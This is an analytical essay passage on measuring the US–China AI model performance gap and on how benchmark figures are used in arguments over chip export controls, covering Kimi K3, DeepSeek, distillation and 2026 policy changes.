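A gap of 2.7% and a lag of half a year can describe the same two models, because the lag depends on both the size of the gap and how fast the leader is improving. In the 2026 AI Index, the top American score on the Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap equals about five months of progress. Epoch AI's scores for March 2026 give a lag of about seven months.

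The importance of a five-month gap depends on how a model is used. Someone who wants help with an email will barely notice the difference between two models if one beats the other 56% of the time. The gap matters more when a new ability appears suddenly, such as breaking into a computer network without human help, because one country then has that ability for several months while the other does not.

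### Kimi K3 and the gap in late 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third on a combined index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

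Some commentators concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* describes a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Epoch AI's scores suggest a gap longer than a couple of weeks. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, almost the same as Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks older. But an earlier American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had scored 158.6 in March, so by Epoch AI's rule Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind.

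In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, guessed that the model's lag was six months, and at least four. He thought the model was probably better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that Moonshot had tested it at maximum effort. He also wrote that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag represents more progress than it used to.

Cybersecurity tests showed a wider gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 software flaws, the best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so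 ordinary users would not get the same performance. The testers did not give an overall estimate of Kimi K3's lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier UK AISI estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

American companies moved ahead again in the fall. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a record ECI of 174, about 17 points above Kimi K3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Kimi K3 dates from July, so the 17-point difference does not measure the current gap. But to keep the American lead at July's five points, a Chinese company would have needed a model that scored about 169.

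### Unreleased models

All of these lags count from a model's release, and companies often finish a model well before then. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had yet passed o3. By then the lag was eight months counted from o3's release, or a year counted from its announcement.

Release dates understate the American lead if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do. A commenter in a 2026 forum thread, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, roughly estimated the true gap at around six months, compared with about two months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before its April release. The estimate relies on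 guesswork about Moonshot's schedule, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too.

The choice of models can also change the measured gap on a single test. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only publicly released models, while its evaluation of GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. On a test of writing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Including Mythos Preview widens the American lead from 19 points to 36.

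## Use of the figures in arguments about the AI race and export controls

After listing the four gaps in the 2025 AI Index, Stanford HAI wrote that the launch of DeepSeek-R1 "raised doubts about the effectiveness of U.S. semiconductor export controls", the rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The sentence links to an article by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published more than two months before the Index. Stanford HAI's shorter edition for policymakers includes the narrowing gap but omits the remark about export controls.

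### The controls and DeepSeek's chips

The United States introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip modified to stay within the limits. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who write on AI policy, judged soon after R1's release that for DeepSeek's work the H800 performed about as well as the H100 that American companies were buying. They therefore date the first real restriction to October 2023, when Washington banned the H800 too.

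The US government later both tightened and loosened its export controls. In April 2025 it required licenses for AI chip sales to China, and Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). The Trump administration later allowed sales to approved Chinese customers under revenue-sharing arrangements, according to The Cipher Brief. In November 2026 the administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers in other countries.

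DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s for $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run and excludes staff, data, infrastructure and earlier experiments. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* could not confirm the number of chips, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would allow the reported efficiency on that hardware. Press reports put DeepSeek's stock at around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. If that is right, the run used about 4% of them.

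R1 came out on 20 January 2025. A week later the Nasdaq fell by more than 3% in a day, and R1's release caused Nvidia's share price to fall by about 17%.

### Arguments that start from a narrow gap

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that, if DeepSeek's cost claims are accurate, the controls may be speeding up China's AI progress. It reasoned that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to use them efficiently, while American companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to do so. It added that once China can also make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods.

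In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls on AI chips "a failure". He cited the drop in Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market from nearly 95% to 50%, rather than the scores of Chinese models. Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang has a stake in the question because Nvidia loses sales under the controls. A ban on Nvidia's best chips would also reduce its market share even if the ban were holding Chinese AI back.

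Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion from the same models in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older and argued that its low cost was roughly what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, so matching Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then nearly a year old, should cost about a quarter as much as training Sonnet had. He counted V3's weaker performance as another factor of two, which brought its expected cost to about an eighth of Sonnet's.

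Amodei said Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's V3 run was five to nine times cheaper, which is close to his trend of a fourfold improvement a year. But the fourfold rate is a guess. His former team's published estimate, from 2020, was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate V3 would have been well ahead of the trend, though the estimate counted only better algorithms and Amodei thinks progress has sped up since.

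He supported the controls because he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips, but millions would be much harder to hide. So he wanted tighter rules, including a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China at the time.

Heim's RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), published three weeks after the Index, made a related case. It predicted that China would match American models that year but argued that this would not be decisive. A country with fewer chips can still put enough of them into one excellent model, but it cannot run that model for as many users, support as many companies or try as many ideas. Heim put American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, but his chart shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China,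 a ratio of about six.

OpenAI used the narrow lead to argue for lighter regulation at home. In a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He asked for relief from state AI laws, citing 781 bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. He wanted to keep export controls. A thin lead makes delay matter more, but the argument holds only if state laws would slow American developers by a significant amount compared with a lead of several months, and the 781 bills were still only proposals.

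In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin questions the idea of a race, including the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence wins a permanent advantage and that the United States must therefore accelerate as hard as it can and deny China as much technology as it can. A narrow gap gives this doubt some support. If the follower arrives a few months later, the leader has little time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage, and both sides have more to gain from limits that bind them equally.

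There are two good replies to the argument that near parity favors an agreement. Amodei argued that AI may soon help build better AI, so even a temporary lead could become a durable one. Close rivals may also race harder than distant ones, since either could win. Near parity therefore makes an agreement more balanced, but not necessarily more likely.

Brookings, Amodei and OpenAI all published before the Index came out, so they were reasoning from DeepSeek's models rather than Stanford's figures. Some of the debate in Congress also focused on DeepSeek. In 2025 Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testified to the House science committee about claims based on DeepSeek's efficiency. He saw some merit in the claim that export controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the claim that high-performance AI does not require huge numbers of advanced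 chips. Senator Tim Scott, opening a hearing on export controls in December 2026, said that losing the race "is not an option" but gave no estimate of who was ahead or by how much (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Whether a narrow gap shows that the controls failed

The end-2024 figures came too early to be a good test of the export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the October 2023 ban. So the gap at the end of 2024 mostly reflects what Chinese companies could do with chips that American rules had allowed them to buy. Data centers built before a ban also keep running for years. In January 2025, Heim and Huang wrote that China was still using older centers with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands.

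Chips also reached China in breach of the rules. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company. Heim equated these with about a million H100s, far more than the tens of thousands of chips in typical smuggling estimates.

That was a failure of enforcement, but it doesn't show that restricting chips makes no difference. The benchmark gap could mean that chips got through despite the rules, which would be a reason for better enforcement, or that Chinese companies can do without the chips, which would be a reason to drop the rules.

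Distillation is another way to narrow a gap. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them, which takes much less computing power than reaching the same ability independently. By January 2025 there were reports that DeepSeek had done this with Western models. Amodei took no position on the reports and accepted DeepSeek's own account of its training. If the reports are right, some of the narrowing came from access to American models, which chip controls do not prevent. Distillation would explain a short lag better than a Chinese lead, since it works best when there is a stronger model to copy.

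It is also unknown how Chinese models would have developed without the controls. They might have caught up sooner or, if Brookings is right about scarcity, been less efficient.

Test scores do not measure how many users a country's AI companies can serve. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to run models rather than develop them. Chinese developers could tie with American ones on all four of the Index's tests and still lack the chips to offer their models to hundreds of millions of users. This is a reasonable defense of the controls, but if neither parity nor a gap in model scores would count against the policy, its supporters should say what would, perhaps the size of Chinese data centers or the price and availability of Chinese AI services.

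### Whether a remaining lag shows that they work

Independent testers have mostly put the lag at four to eight months. The export controls may explain it, but so may other differences, such as American private investment in AI, which was almost twelve times China's in 2024. On Epoch AI's scale, the lag also shrank sharply during 2024, soon after the ban on the H800. Judging the controls by the lag alone would therefore mean concluding that they had stopped working.

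Amodei himself wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies. If so, the controls can explain little of the seven to ten months by which he thought V3 trailed. He also argued that without the controls, DeepSeek would have had a full fleet of H100s instead of the mix it reportedly owned, which included weaker chips. This is a better argument because the controls directly affect which chips DeepSeek could get.

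Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave some of the most direct evidence when he said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Heim and Huang quote this and also credit him with admitting a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. In the words they quote, however, he makes a slightly different point, that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power to get the same result because they were about half as efficient in training and half as efficient in using data. The chip rules do not obviously explain that inefficiency, and it fits poorly with Brookings' account, in which scarcity made Chinese engineers the more efficient ones.

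Forecasts are a fairer test because they were made before the outcomes were known. Amodei expected that rising training costs would soon limit how many companies could make good reasoning models. Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind on Epoch AI's scale, so the gap had not widened as he predicted. He could fairly reply that he was counting on well-enforced controls, and that Washington had since allowed some chip sales. Heim's forecast missed in the other direction. He expected China to match American models in 2025, but at the end of that year the American lead on the same scale was 8.6 points, about the same as a year earlier.

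### How the figures change in retelling

The 2025 figures were still circulating in altered form a year later. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the American lead had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are the Index's gaps for the end of 2023, not May. The Next Web also left out the 13.5-point gap on MMMU, which is the correct lower end of the range.

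The larger mistake is to treat the two sets of numbers as one series, because the 2023 figures are differences between test scores and the 2.7% is a difference between Arena scores. On the Arena alone, the US lead had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model, according to an article in The Next Web. The same article nevertheless described the 2.7% gap as "shrinking".

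The date may come from the Arena data. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the 39-point lead of March 2026. The Next Web could therefore have made much the same point correctly using only Arena scores, as long as it did not say that the gap was still shrinking.

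Stanford's own staff have also simplified the figures. Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford HAI, presented the 2025 Index at a conference in Singapore that July, in a talk printed in *Fortune*'s *AI keeps getting more powerful, making it harder to judge* (2025). He said that open-weight models had cut their gap with closed ones from 8% to 1.7% "on some benchmarks", but both percentages come from the Arena alone. He also said he did not want to encourage the idea of an arms race, and then predicted that "at this rate" China would surpass the United States in model performance within a year. In its introduction, *Fortune* turned this prediction into a statement that China "is poised to overtake the U.S."

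Extrapolating from these tests makes little sense. On MMLU, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in 2024. Another year at that rate would put China 16.9 points ahead, and if the best American score stayed at 92.3%, the best Chinese model would have to score 109%. A year after Wald's talk, American models still led on Epoch AI's scale.

American and Chinese outlets interpreted the scores similarly but often used them for different purposes. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported in 2025 that the American advantage in quality "has been closing quickly" and quoted Allen warning that China could catch up "if the United States falls off its game". Stanford's summary of the 2026 edition said that China "appears to have nearly erased" the lead, and Rogelberg's headline took "nearly erased" from it without the word "appears".

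Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described the result as the start of a new phase, in which model scores matter less than infrastructure, jobs and the environment. Chinese state media preferred to quote Americans, with the broadcaster CGTN (2025) reporting OpenAI's admission that the American advantage was shrinking and *China Daily* running Jensen Huang's verdict on the controls under the headline *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief* (Ma, 2025). In this handful of articles, American writers use the narrow gap as a warning, while Chinese media present it as proof of American failure.

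### Policy in late 2026

By late 2026 Washington was tightening the controls again. On 15 November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, announced a rule on remote access, through which Chinese companies could rent time on restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. Brookings had named remote access as a weakness in January 2025.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying buyers with American headquarters. All the Chinese models compared so far were trained before the rule existed, so those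 results cannot show whether it works.

Testifying before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced AI chips had been smuggled to China.

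In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang said that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. The last aim is an argument for selling chips widely, which is in tension with strict controls. He also said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not repeat the claim that the controls had failed.

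Critics of export controls can cite the admission as evidence that chips get past the controls, while supporters can use it to argue that Chinese models owe some of their progress to chips the rules should have kept out. Deciding between these arguments would require knowing how many chips were smuggled and how many models developers trained on them, but the written statement gives neither number.
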